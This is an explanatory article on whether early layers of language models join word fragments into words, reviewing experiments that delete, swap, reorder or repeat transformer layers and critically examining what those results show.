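# Detokenization in the early layers of language models: the evidence from deleting and swapping layers

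## Tokens, layers, and what it means to delete or swap a layer

Large language models, the neural networks that generate text in chatbots and coding assistants, take in text as tokens, many of which are only fragments of words. Detokenization is a proposed early stage of processing in which the first layers of the network join these fragments into representations of whole words and names, which later layers then use. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, made detokenization the first of four stages in a general hypothesis about how such models work. Part of their case rests on two crude interventions, removing a single layer from a trained model and swapping the order of two neighbouring layers. They found that models mostly keep working when the change is in the middle of the network but break down when it is at the very beginning. How relevant this result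 is to detokenization depends on what the two interventions do to a model.

### Words in pieces

A token is a unit of text from the model's fixed vocabulary, either a whole word or a fragment of one. Developers typically settle the vocabulary before training, with a method called byte-pair encoding that keeps frequent words intact and splits rare ones. Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, including the word "fish". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) shows that the tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which corresponds to "north" or "east". Capitalization also affects the split, so "Hawaii" takes two tokens and "hawaii" takes four.

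The network receives a list of numbers, one per token, each pointing to an entry in the vocabulary. A token's identity is the vocabulary entry at its position, as opposed to what the token means in context. The fragment "ort" has the same identity in every text, but what it contributes to "northeastern" depends on its neighbours.

In detokenization, a language model combines the tokens that spell a word or name into an internal representation of that word or name. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) report in *From Tokens to Words* that this representation forms at the word's last token, the first position where a model that processes text from left to right has access to the whole word.

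Detokenization can fail when a model receives an ordinary word in pieces. Llama-2-7b has a single token for "advanced", but Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, gave it the word as two tokens, split in two different ways. After ad + vanced, the model predicted much the same continuations as after the intact word, including "technology". After advance + d, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the d had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet".

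Researchers define detokenization differently. Busigin and Pinter study only words that also exist as single tokens in the vocabulary, so that they can compare the split word with the intact one. Feucht and colleagues include names such as "Neil Young" and idioms such as "break a leg". Lad and colleagues use a still broader definition, which covers any integration of local context that turns raw tokens into coherent entities. If an early layer gathers information from nearby tokens, that is evidence for detokenization in this last sense, but the layer may not be assembling words.

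Programmers also use "detokenization" to mean turning tokens back into text. *SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018), a widely used tokenizer, detokenizes the numbers 151, 88, 21, 887 and 6 into "Hello world." vLLM, a program for running language models, has a module called a detokenizer that does this for each newly generated token. This conversion happens after the network has produced the token, and the layer experiments don't involve it.

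### From embedding to prediction

The network first looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding. In Llama-2-7b, each vector has 4,096 coordinates. The model then keeps one vector at every token position, and each layer adds to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this running total as a residual stream that every layer reads from and writes to, and this picture is now standard.

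A layer has two parts. Attention is the part that moves information between positions: each position assigns weights to itself and to the positions before it, and collects a weighted mixture of what they hold. If anything is to bring "n", "ort" and "he" together with "astern", attention has to do it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each position separately, without reading the others. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the arithmetic for the usual design. With h for the residual stream and Norm for a rescaling step,

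- attention computes a = Attention(Norm(h)),
- the MLP computes m = MLP(Norm(h + a)),
- the layer passes on h + a + m.

Some models differ in detail. In the Pythia family, which many of these experiments use, attention and MLP run side by side, so the MLP does not see its own layer's attention output. Either way a layer takes h and returns h plus something that depends on h, and one can write it as

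h → h + f(h)

where f(h) stands for everything the layer adds. Numbering starts at zero, so the 32 layers of Llama-2-7b run from layer 0 to layer 31.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. This output distribution is the model's prediction of the next token.

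### The two interventions

Deleting a layer means setting its f(h) to zero. The layer's step becomes h → h, so the next layer receives the deleted layer's input unchanged. This is also called skipping or dropping the layer, or zero ablation. A gentler variant, mean ablation, replaces f(h) with its average. Zero ablation removes even this average, which the layer adds regardless of the text and which later layers may have come to rely on during training.

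Swapping means running two adjacent layers in the opposite order. The weights stay unchanged, so each layer receives a kind of input it did not receive during training. For every swap of layers ℓ and ℓ+1, Lad and colleagues also ran the model with layer ℓ deleted.

With f₁ and f₂ for what two neighbouring layers add, the stream after both of them is

- in the normal order: h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h))
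- with the first layer deleted: h + f₂(h)
- with the two swapped: h + f₂(h) + f₁(h + f₂(h))

### Measuring the damage

Researchers mostly judge the altered model by its output distribution. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far that distribution is from the original model's. If the original model gives token t probability P(t) and the altered model gives it Q(t), the divergence is the sum of P(t) · ln(P(t)/Q(t)) over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. For the good split of "advanced", ad + vanced, Busigin and Pinter measured a divergence of 0.05 from the intact word.

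A simpler measure, top-1 agreement, is the share of positions at which the original and altered models rank the same token first. Lad and colleagues call it relative accuracy, but a match counts just as much when both models are wrong.

The two measures can give sharply conflicting results. Suppose the original model gives "cat" 50%, "dog" 45% and everything else 5%. If an altered model gives "cat" 45% and "dog" 50%, the top prediction changes, but the KL divergence is only about 0.005. If it instead gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the top prediction stays the same, but the divergence is about 0.69.

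The logit lens reads predictions partway through the network by applying the final normalisation and output matrix directly to the residual stream after an intermediate layer. In effect, it deletes every later layer. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the method fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, the way features are encoded can drift from layer to layer, so an unreadable early state does not show that the information is missing.

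### Why a swap should usually do less harm

Deleting the first layer removes f₁(h) from the stream and changes the second layer's output from f₂(h + f₁(h)) to f₂(h). In a swap, both layers still run and add their outputs to the stream, but their inputs change. The second layer's input no longer includes the first layer's output, and the first layer's input now includes the second's.

To put a size on this one needs the slope of each layer. For a function that takes in a vector and gives out a vector, the slope is a table of numbers called the Jacobian, in which each entry gives the rate at which one output coordinate changes as one input coordinate changes. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the input gives, approximately, the resulting change in the output. With J₁ and J₂ for the Jacobians of f₁ and f₂ at h, and f₁ and f₂ short for f₁(h) and f₂(h),

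f₂(h + f₁) ≈ f₂ + J₂·f₁

and likewise f₁(h + f₂) ≈ f₁ + J₁·f₂. Putting these into the three formulas and subtracting from the normal order gives the error that each intervention leaves in the stream:

- deleting the first layer: f₁ + J₂·f₁
- swapping: J₂·f₁ − J₁·f₂

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, uses the same expression for the swap, with the sign reversed.

The deletion error includes f₁ in full, while each term of the swap error is the product of one layer's slope and the other layer's output. If both layers were ten times weaker, the deletion error would fall roughly tenfold and the swap error roughly a hundredfold. The two terms of the swap error may also partly cancel. Swapping should therefore have the greatest advantage over deletion where each layer changes the stream only slightly. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers in the second half, except the last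 few, add much less relative to the size of the stream than those in the first half.

As an example of the sizes involved, suppose h is a single number rather than a vector, with h = 1, f₁(h) = 0.2h and f₂(h) = 0.1h².

| Run | Steps | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 1 → 1.2 → 1.344 | 1.344 | – |
| Swapped | 1 → 1.1 → 1.32 | 1.32 | 0.024 |
| First layer deleted | 1 → 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.244 |
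| Second layer deleted | 1 → 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.144 |

Deleting the first layer causes about ten times as much error as the swap. Both slopes are 0.2 at h = 1, so the approximation gives a swap error of 0.2 · 0.2 − 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02 and a deletion error of 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24. Both estimates are 0.004 too low because of the curvature of f₂. Deleting the first layer also reduces what the second layer adds, from 0.144 in the normal run to 0.1, a drop of about 31%. Csordás and colleagues measure this kind of change in real models by skipping a layer and recording how much each later layer's contribution shifts.

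A swap can still cause a larger error than a deletion if a layer has a steep slope, because a small change in its input then causes a large change in what it adds. Suppose the first layer of the example were f₁(h) = 5h − 4.8. At h = 1 it still adds 0.2, so the normal output and both deletion errors stay the same, but its slope is now 5. After a swap it receives 1.1 and adds 0.7, which takes the output to 1.8. The error is 0.456, nearly twice that of deleting the layer.

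Such layers exist. Garcia estimated, for each layer of GPT-2 Medium, the largest factor by which f stretches a small change in its input. This factor averaged about 17.7 over ten prompts at layer 0, lay between 0.75 and 1.8 at layers 1 to 22, and reached 2.2 at the last layer. In Pythia-410M it was about 15 at layer 0 but rose again towards the end, to about 12 at the last layer. Even factors near 1 are too large for the algebra to guarantee that a swap has a mild effect, because they allow the interaction terms to be as large as the layers' outputs. But these are worst-case figures, and one layer's output will rarely point in the direction to which its neighbour is most sensitive. The later layers also transform any error from the swap before it reaches the output distribution, where KL divergence is measured.

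### What a mild swap is evidence of

A harmless swap does not necessarily mean that the two layers do much the same job. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021), a study of an older language model, found that swapping layers further apart generally hurt accuracy more, and takes this as a sign that adjacent layers are more similar. But swapping layers further apart also changes the input of every layer in between, so it should do more damage whether or not adjacent layers are more similar.

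The formula explains why the inference fails for neighbours too. The swap error is zero if two layers are identical, but it is also zero if they don't interact. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, x and y, and one layer adds 0.2x to the first while the other adds 0.1y² to the second. Neither layer reads what the other writes, so their order makes no difference. But they do different jobs, and deleting either one loses something the other cannot supply. A small swap error shows that two layers interact weakly, or that their effects on each other happen to cancel.

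Testing whether one layer can stand in for another requires a separate experiment. Garcia copied one layer's weights into another's slot, so that the first layer ran twice and the second not at all, and scored each pair by the worse of the two directions. In Qwen3-8B, swapping layers 25 and 26 gave a KL divergence of 0.056, while replacing one with the other gave 0.334. Of the 102 pairs tested in that model, all at most three layers apart, 18 had a divergence below 0.10 when swapped, but none did when one layer replaced the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, 27 of the 31 adjacent pairs stayed below 0.05 even on replacement. Those neighbours may be near-duplicates, but two layers that each add very little would also pass this test.

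## What happens when one layer is deleted or swapped with its neighbour

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reported the effects of deleting single layers a year before Lad and colleagues did. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other caused a nearly imperceptible rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Lad and colleagues also swapped neighbouring layers, ran both interventions on two families of models, and based a hypothesis about the whole network on the results.

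Lad, Lee and colleagues first released their study in 2024. They presented a revised version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, adding two newer model families, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

### Models, text and measures

In 2024, Lad and colleagues deleted each layer and swapped each adjacent pair, one at a time, in eight models small enough to run on a single graphics card. Four were OpenAI's GPT-2 models, which range from 124 million parameters in 12 layers to 1.5 billion in 48. The other four were Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, which range from 410 million parameters in 24 layers to 6.9 billion in 32. The researchers also included three of Microsoft's Phi models, with 1.3 to 2.7 billion parameters, in their measurements of neurons and intermediate predictions, but did not delete or swap layers in those models.

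The test text was one million tokens from random sequences of the Pile, a large text collection that EleutherAI used to train Pythia and that resembles GPT-2's training data. Text unlike the training data would have caused errors unrelated to the deleted or swapped layers.

Swapping layers 3 and 4 gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, and deleting layer 3 gives 1, 2, 4, 5. The two models differ only in whether layer 3 runs after layer 4 or not at all. If the swapped model does better, layer 3 must still be adding something useful, even though it now receives input that layer 4 has already changed.

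Besides KL divergence and top-1 agreement, Lad and colleagues recorded the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability across tokens. Entropy is the sum of −P(t) · ln P(t) over all tokens t. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a GPT-2 model's entropy is at most about 10.8, which it reaches when every token has the same probability.

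### The first layer, the middle and the last

Deleting the first layer or swapping it with the second severely damaged the models' predictions. The models spread their probability thinly over many tokens, which gives high entropy, whereas a model that confidently predicted the same token everywhere would have low entropy. This is consistent with later layers that can use little of the information in the residual stream they receive.

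Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, and swaps did less harm than deletions in all the models. Lad and colleagues note that earlier experiments on image models gave similar results. They take the mild effect of swaps as evidence that some of a model's operations commute, meaning their order makes no difference, but add that this needs further experiments.

The best-known result from the study is that models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. This range appears only in the abstract and covers deletions and swaps together. It can't include every run, because deleting or swapping the first layer destroys the predictions. It either leaves out the ends of the network or averages over layers, and an average would easily hide the collapse. In a 24-layer model, if retained accuracy were 0% for one layer and 90% for each of the other 23, the average would still be 86%.

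"Accuracy" is ambiguous here too. It could mean how often the altered model is right compared with the original, or how often the two models make the same prediction. Suppose the original model gets 50 of 100 tokens right and the altered model gets 45. The altered model has kept 90% of the original's accuracy, but the two might agree on only 60 tokens because they can make different mistakes. The study's graphs show agreement with the original model, so the range probably refers to agreement.

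Swapping the last two layers of a Pythia model caused a high-entropy collapse much like the one at the beginning of the network, while GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. GPT-2 was also more robust overall. Lad and colleagues suggest two reasons. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so discourages it from relying on any one part. GPT-2 layers are also smaller. GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B are about the same size, but the first has 48 layers and the second has 24, so deleting one Pythia layer removes about twice as much of the model. The study doesn't establish which of these matters more, or whether the cause is that Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel.

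### Why a model can spare a middle layer

Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to the residual stream. Because each layer only adds to the stream, information can go around any layer as well as through it. Such a network may behave like a collection of shallower networks that share parts, so removing one layer would disable only some of them. The idea comes from work on ResNets, image-recognition networks with the same kind of bypass. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* notes that ResNets survived the deletion of single layers, while comparable networks without the bypass did not.

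The residual stream may explain why a model generally still works after a layer is deleted. But it also bypasses the first layer, so something else must explain why deleting that layer is the exception.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in most of the major open-source models they examined, adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the stream. This would make deletions look milder, because removing a layer also removes the next layer's correction to it. In the notation used above, deleting the first of two layers leaves an error of about f₁ + J₂·f₁, where J₂·f₁ is the second layer's response to the first layer's output. If the second layer normally cancels half of that output, J₂·f₁ is −½f₁ and the error shrinks to ½f₁.

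The same cancellation would make swaps worse, because the swap error, J₂·f₁ − J₁·f₂, would also include −½f₁. Unless the J₁·f₂ term happened to offset this, swaps would lose most of their advantage over deletions. In GPT-2 and Pythia, swaps kept their advantage, which suggests that cancellation this strong is not typical of these models, at least as far as the approximation holds.

### Four stages and the evidence for them

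Lad and colleagues divide the network into four stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. They caution that the boundaries are fuzzy, so a model may be carrying out more than one stage at the same depth. They also note that the stages describe averages over many tokens, and that the processing of a particular kind of token, such as a name in a factual question, may differ.

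Detokenization, the joining of word fragments into words, requires a model to combine information from nearby tokens in its early layers. Lad and colleagues therefore measured the share of attention each layer gives to the previous five tokens, and found that it was highest in the early layers. Attention also added more to the residual stream than the MLPs did in the first few layers, and less in later ones.

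Both findings fit detokenization, but they also fit many other uses of local context. Five tokens usually cover several words, and a model might use them to work out grammar or recognise a common phrase. The share can also fall in later layers for a reason unrelated to words. If many later heads attend to the first token of the text, as happens with attention sinks, less attention remains for the neighbours.

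More specific evidence comes from a single attention head, one of the units that work in parallel within a layer's attention part, each with its own attention weights. Lad and colleagues compared 16-token inputs whose last four tokens spelled a single word with 16-token inputs whose last four tokens did not. In layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, head 5 moved information from the earlier tokens of the word to its last token. The last token attended most strongly to the word's first token and progressively less to the ones after it. This pattern was absent when the last four tokens did not form a word. Lad and colleagues call this kind of head a "subjoiner" head, a term they take from Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita.

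A head that simply attended more to closer tokens would attend most to the fragment just before the last one. This head did the reverse, so it seems to respond to where the word begins. The result concerns only one head in one model, though, and attention weights only show where a head reads from. Lad and colleagues did not remove the head to see whether the model could still recognise the word.

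In the next stage, **feature engineering**, the model is supposed to work out what the text means without settling on a next token. Much of the support comes from earlier research. Studies of factual recall had found important steps in the MLPs of this region. Probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from a model's internal state, had also become steadily more accurate through the region when tested on places and dates. The 2025 revision adds probes that test whether the state at a word reveals which of its meanings fits the context, and their accuracy peaks in the middle of the model.

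Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer to show that the model was not yet predicting. The KL divergence between the intermediate and final predictions stayed high and barely fell through the first half of the network. But the logit lens can miss information held in another format, so this result does not prove that the model has no prediction yet. The probes are better evidence for this stage because each is trained on the layer it reads, though a probe can find information that the model does not use.

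**Prediction ensembling.** From about the halfway point, the intermediate predictions start to approach the final one. Lad and colleagues looked for the cause in individual MLP neurons. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. Multiplying this vector by the output matrix gives one number per vocabulary token, which is how much the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's score. For most neurons, no tokens stand out. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a small group of tokens, so their numbers have a heavy-tailed distribution with a positive skew. Suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a small group, so their distribution is also heavy-tailed but has a negative skew.

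Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of all 11 models and were most common at about 85% of the depth. KL divergence fell as they became more common. In the Phi models, prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer and suppression neurons 25%. These densities were five to eight times those in GPT-2 and three to seven times those in Pythia. Phi-1 had fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models and also approached its final prediction more slowly.

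This way of classifying neurons ignores what later layers do with a neuron's output. That hardly matters near the end of the network, but a neuron at the midpoint still has half the layers after it, and it may mainly supply them with information. Some of the rise in prediction neurons could therefore reflect a change in the format of neurons' outputs, from one that later layers use to one that the output matrix uses.

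The word "ensembling" implies that many neurons contribute jointly to a prediction. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained probes on the activity of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to tell whether the next token was "ing". Probes on some single suppression neurons were about as accurate as the model. Probes on several neurons were more accurate than any single-neuron probe, and those on groups of prediction neurons sometimes outperformed the model.

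The result is weaker than it sounds, because a classifier with several useful inputs will nearly always beat one with a single input, whether or not the model combines those inputs in the same way. The comparison with the model isn't quite fair either. The probe predicted yes or no for one suffix, and half the examples were yes and half were no, while the model had to choose from its entire vocabulary.

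In the last few layers, the residual sharpening stage, prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons outnumber them. In all 11 models, the MLPs also produce their largest outputs in these layers. Lad and colleagues propose that these layers remove features the model no longer needs and suppress unlikely tokens. When they deleted only each layer's MLP in separate runs on GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, the damage grew in the final layers.

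In some Pythia models, the entropy of the next-token distribution sometimes rises in the last layers, as if these layers were moderating predictions that had become too confident. If they only sharpened the distribution, its entropy should fall. Lad and colleagues renamed this stage "residual calibration" in 2025, which fits the behaviour better.

GPT-2 also fits the scheme less neatly because its attention output increases suddenly in the last layer, which doesn't happen in the other model families. Lad and colleagues speculate that this is because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end.

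*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), by other researchers, applies the scheme to models that make predictions from tables of data and describes counterparts of the last three stages. In the counterpart of feature engineering, the model builds features that depend on the labels in the table, whereas a language model builds them from the surrounding tokens.

### What the swapped layers write

The KL divergence after a swap can be small whether the two layers behaved as usual or adapted to their new places. To distinguish these cases, Lad and colleagues compared what each layer added to the residual stream in its usual and swapped positions, separately for attention and MLP, in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, whatever their lengths.

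With f₁ and f₂ for two neighbouring layers and h for the stream before them, the comparisons for the layer that moves forward are

- self-similarity: f₂(h) with f₂(h + f₁(h)), or what the layer writes in its new place against what it normally writes
- index similarity: f₂(h) with f₁(h), or what it writes in its new place against what the layer it replaced would have written there
- adjacent similarity: f₁(h) with f₂(h + f₁(h)), or what the two neighbours write in the unaltered model.

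Self-similarity was generally high, so most layers produced much the same output after a swap. But for MLPs in the feature-engineering region, index similarity was higher than both other measures, so an MLP moved one place forward produced something closer to its predecessor's usual output than to its own. This effect was stronger in Pythia than in GPT-2.

Suppose two identical layers each correct the largest error in the stream. In normal order, the first corrects error A and the second corrects error B, the largest one left. If the second layer is moved ahead of the first, it corrects A instead. Its output then matches what the first layer normally produces and looks nothing like its own usual output. Lad and colleagues see the measurements as support for this kind of step-by-step refinement, in which neighbouring layers share a task and each works on what the previous one has left.

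However, the comparison itself produces part of the effect. Index similarity compares two layers that read the same stream, while the other two measures compare outputs from different streams. If an MLP's output depends heavily on its input, index similarity will tend to be higher for that reason alone.

About halfway through the network, the MLPs keep their self-similarity, but their outputs become nearly perpendicular to those of their neighbours, which suggests more specialised functions. Swapping neighbouring layers still has only mild effects through much of this region. This could happen if neighbours with different functions hardly interact. In the second half of Pythia, the attention parts become more sensitive to their position and less like their neighbours, while in GPT-2 they become more like their neighbours.

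### From a fragile first layer to word assembly

Lad and colleagues list catastrophic sensitivity to deletion and swapping as the observable sign of the detokenization stage, but their own account of the first layer doesn't support this. They infer from the collapse after deleting layer 0 that it is less a normal layer than an extension of the embedding, which finishes turning each token into a vector the rest of the network can use. They place the joining of nearby tokens into words immediately after that, and the subjoiner head they found is in layer 2. If so, the one layer whose removal is catastrophic acts before detokenization begins.

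*Copy Suppression* (2023), a detailed study of one attention head in GPT-2 Small, independently supports the idea of an extended embedding, at least in GPT-2. It notes that later parts of the model often rely more on the output of the first MLP than on the embedding itself. One possible reason is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. Without any layers in between, the model's score for token b after token a would be the dot product of their two vectors, which is the same in either order, so "York" would get the same score after "New" as "New" after "York". Something has to break this symmetry early on, and the first MLP is well placed to do so. Pythia avoids this problem by using separate matrices, but its first layer is just as fragile, so the shared matrix can't be the full explanation.

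*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* notes that the first layer was also exceptionally important in the experiments on ResNets, which are image networks and so have no word fragments to join. The paper suggests that the first layer's importance is a general phenomenon.

The damage from deleting layer 0 is also too broad to come only from losing the ability to join word fragments. Tokenizers keep frequent words whole, so at most positions in ordinary English there is no broken word to repair. A model that had lost only this ability should do badly on rare words and names and fairly well elsewhere. Lad and colleagues define detokenization more widely, as any integration of local context. They could therefore attribute the damage to a loss of all local context, which would hurt almost everywhere, but deleting layer 0 doesn't cause such a loss.

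The paper argues that without the first layer, the rest of the network is "blind to the immediate context". But every later layer has its own attention and can still read earlier positions. The later layers lose what the first layer adds to each position, and the question is how much of that came from neighbouring positions.

On this point the two versions of the study differ. The 2024 version makes a narrow claim about models such as Pythia, in which attention and MLP run side by side: there, the first MLP depends only on the current token. The 2025 revision extends this to the first layer in general. The narrow claim is correct and the general one is not. Writing e for the embedding at one position and a for what the first attention part adds there, the stream after layer 0 is

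- in Pythia: e + a + MLP(Norm(e))
- in GPT-2: e + a + MLP(Norm(e + a)).

The term a is a weighted mixture of information from the current position and all earlier ones. At the last fragment of "northeastern", for example, Pythia's first MLP would receive only "astern", but the first attention part can add information from "n", "ort" and "he" to the stream by the end of the layer. In GPT-2, the first MLP receives that information too. *Copy Suppression* also treats the first MLP of GPT-2 Small as a function of the token alone, but only after switching the attention off. In an intact model, the first layer depends on the current token alone only at the very first position, which has no earlier tokens, or if every head attends only to its own position.

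This correction slightly strengthens the case for early word assembly, because it means layer 0 could do some of the assembly. If the layer read only the current token, deleting it would provide no evidence about joining tokens. But the inference is still fragile, because deleting a layer that also reads neighbours removes both the reworking of single tokens and the mixing of neighbouring ones, and the collapse could come from either loss.

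Pythia can be used to test whether deleting the first layer causes a collapse because the model loses information from neighbouring tokens. Its first MLP receives no information from other tokens, so if deleting that MLP alone caused the full collapse, the cause couldn't be missing information from neighbours. Lad and colleagues deleted attention and MLP separately in Pythia 1.4B, but their conclusion from those runs is about the final layers.

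Swapping layers 0 and 1 is similarly ambiguous. Layer 0 still runs and can still attend to neighbouring tokens, but layer 1 now receives raw embeddings, which were never its input in training, and layer 0 receives a stream that layer 1 has altered. Garcia estimates that layer 0 of GPT-2 Medium can amplify a small change in its input about 17-fold, which suggests that this second effect could be large by itself. The result shows that layer 0 needs to come first, but this would be true of an extended embedding whether or not it joined tokens into words.

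Deleting one of the layers just after the first (layers 1 to 3) does little harm on average, but this is not evidence against word assembly in those layers. Several layers may each do part of the assembly, so that the others make up for a missing one. Averaging could also hide the damage, and Lad and colleagues warn that their averages may conceal effects on particular kinds of token. Suppose one position in 20 is the end of a split word, and deleting layer 2 raises the KL divergence by 1 at those positions and by nothing elsewhere. The average would rise by only 0.05, although the model had become much worse at the ends of split words.

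If deleting an early layer did much more damage at the last token of split words than at comparable words that the tokenizer leaves whole, that would tie the layer to word assembly more directly than an average over a million tokens can. Busigin and Pinter trace split words through the model by activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another. They also place word assembly mainly in the early layers, and their evidence doesn't depend on the collapse at layer 0.

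## Skipping, reordering and repeating blocks of middle layers

Lad and colleagues altered one layer or one pair of layers at a time. Other researchers have skipped, shuffled or repeated whole blocks of middle layers, and many models still work afterwards. This makes the middle layers look interchangeable, but that could mean three different things:

- the layers share a representation space, so each can read the residual stream that any other leaves behind
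- their order matters little
- they do the same thing, so one could replace another.

The third claim implies the other two, but both could be true without it. Layers that do different jobs can run in either order if they don't interact, and the same point applies to swaps of neighbouring layers.

The first claim matters most for detokenization. If the layers share a representation space only from about layer 4 onwards, the earlier layers must convert the tokens into a format the later layers can use, and this conversion could include joining word fragments.

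### Six ways to run the middle of a model

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested all three claims in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They compared layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to a canvas or passes it on untouched. Their main models were Llama-2-7b and Google's BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads text in both directions. The Llama results are easier to interpret because the standard tests for BERT include some retraining, so BERT had a chance to adapt.

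The researchers altered a block of layers in the middle of the network and widened it step by step towards both ends. They ran the block in six ways:

- skipped entirely
- in reverse order
- in random order, averaged over ten different shuffles
- in parallel, with every layer receiving the same input and the average of their results going on to the next layer
- in parallel and looped, with that average going through the block again, three times in all for the main comparison
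- with every layer in the block replaced by a copy of the centre layer, which is layer 16 in Llama-2-7b.

Sun and colleagues tested Llama on science questions, common sense, pronouns, maths word problems and predicting the last word of a passage. They rescaled each score so that guessing counted as 0 and the intact model as 1, then took the median.

Scores fell gradually as the skipped block of middle layers widened. Reversing or shuffling the layers did less damage than skipping them, so the layers still contributed something useful when their input came from a different layer than usual. Shuffling did less damage than reversing. Sun and colleagues suggest that this may be because reversal puts every pair of layers in the wrong order. A shuffle leaves about half the pairs in the right order.

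Running the layers in parallel was also better than skipping them, but worse than reversing them. The looped version did best. Copying the centre layer did worst by far, and scores soon fell to chance.

If the middle layers were identical, copying one of them over the others would change nothing, so the collapse with copies rules out the third claim in its strict form. It's not obvious why copying a layer does more damage than skipping the layers, but Sun and colleagues found that the repeated layer pushed the residual stream further and further from its usual range, while the stream stayed close to its usual pattern when they skipped the same layers.

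To see how this can happen, suppose the stream has five coordinates and each of five layers adds 1 to a different coordinate, whatever its input.

| How the five layers run | What they add | Distance from the normal result |
|---|---|---|
| In any order | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| In parallel, looped three times | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.89 |
| In parallel | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.79 |
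| Skipped | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2.24 |
| Centre layer five times | (0, 0, 5, 0, 0) | 4.47 |

The copies leave out four contributions and add the fifth five times, so they do twice as much damage as skipping. Layers with different functions and almost no interaction would therefore produce most of the ranking that Sun and colleagues found. The example is too simple in one respect, because layer order has no effect in it but had some effect in Llama.

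It also suggests why parallel layers did worse than reversed ones, a result that Sun and colleagues call curious. If M layers each return the stream plus their own contribution, the average of their results is

h + (f₁(h) + f₂(h) + … + f_M(h)) / M

so the block adds only 1/M of what its layers would add together. Each further loop adds roughly the same amount again, and about M loops restore the full sum. Sun and colleagues did find that the best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. Their own explanation is that some layers contribute only after others have done their part, as a painter of wheels might wait for the body of a car. That may also be true, but the averaging would produce the pattern without it.

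### Where the shared space begins

Sun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the residual streams at different depths to find out which layers share a representation space. In Llama-2-13b, which has 40 layers, they found four groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the middle layers, and the last one or two layers. In the smaller Llama-2-7b, the group after layer 0 had two layers instead of three.

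Layers 1 to 3 are about where one would expect word assembly, but similarity alone can't show what changes there. Because the residual stream is a running total, its states at two depths will be similar if the layers in between add little, whether or not those layers could process each other's input. Csordás and colleagues found that neighbouring streams in Llama 3.1 70B often had a similarity close to 1, and attributed this to such models' known tendency to keep all their vectors within a narrow range of directions. Sun and colleagues rely more on the match between similarity and the results of skipping and swapping, since the layers that look alike are also the ones that can be skipped or swapped with little damage.

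Sun and colleagues compared Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, but their account of how the beginning group scales is inconsistent. They report that the beginning layers make up a smaller share of larger models, then conclude that the number of these layers grows in proportion to the total, which would keep their share fixed.

These changes, especially reordering, also reduced Pythia's performance more than Llama-2's, while Mistral-7B's results were similar to Llama-2's. The effect of reordering middle layers therefore depends on the model family.

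### Arithmetic suffers first

Under most of the changes, performance fell furthest on maths word problems and science questions. In one example, a parallel version of Llama-2-7b had to work out the cost of three sets of clothes. It correctly set out to multiply each price by three, but gave three times $16.50 as $50.50 and three times $42 as $142.

Sun and colleagues infer that step-by-step reasoning depends more on the order of layers than do tasks that mainly require knowing what words mean. This fits the example, but the tests also differ in how many mistakes a model can make and still answer correctly. A single wrong digit can ruin a worked solution, whereas a multiple-choice test only requires the right option to score highest. If an altered model got each token right 98% of the time, it would get through a 60-token calculation without a mistake only about 30% of the time.

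### What later layers and later tokens lose

Csordás and colleagues measured how much later layers depend on the output of earlier ones by skipping one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten maths problems. If a later layer normally adds c to the residual stream and adds c′ after the skip, the relative change is the length of c − c′ divided by the length of c. They recorded the largest change over all positions and problems to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally.

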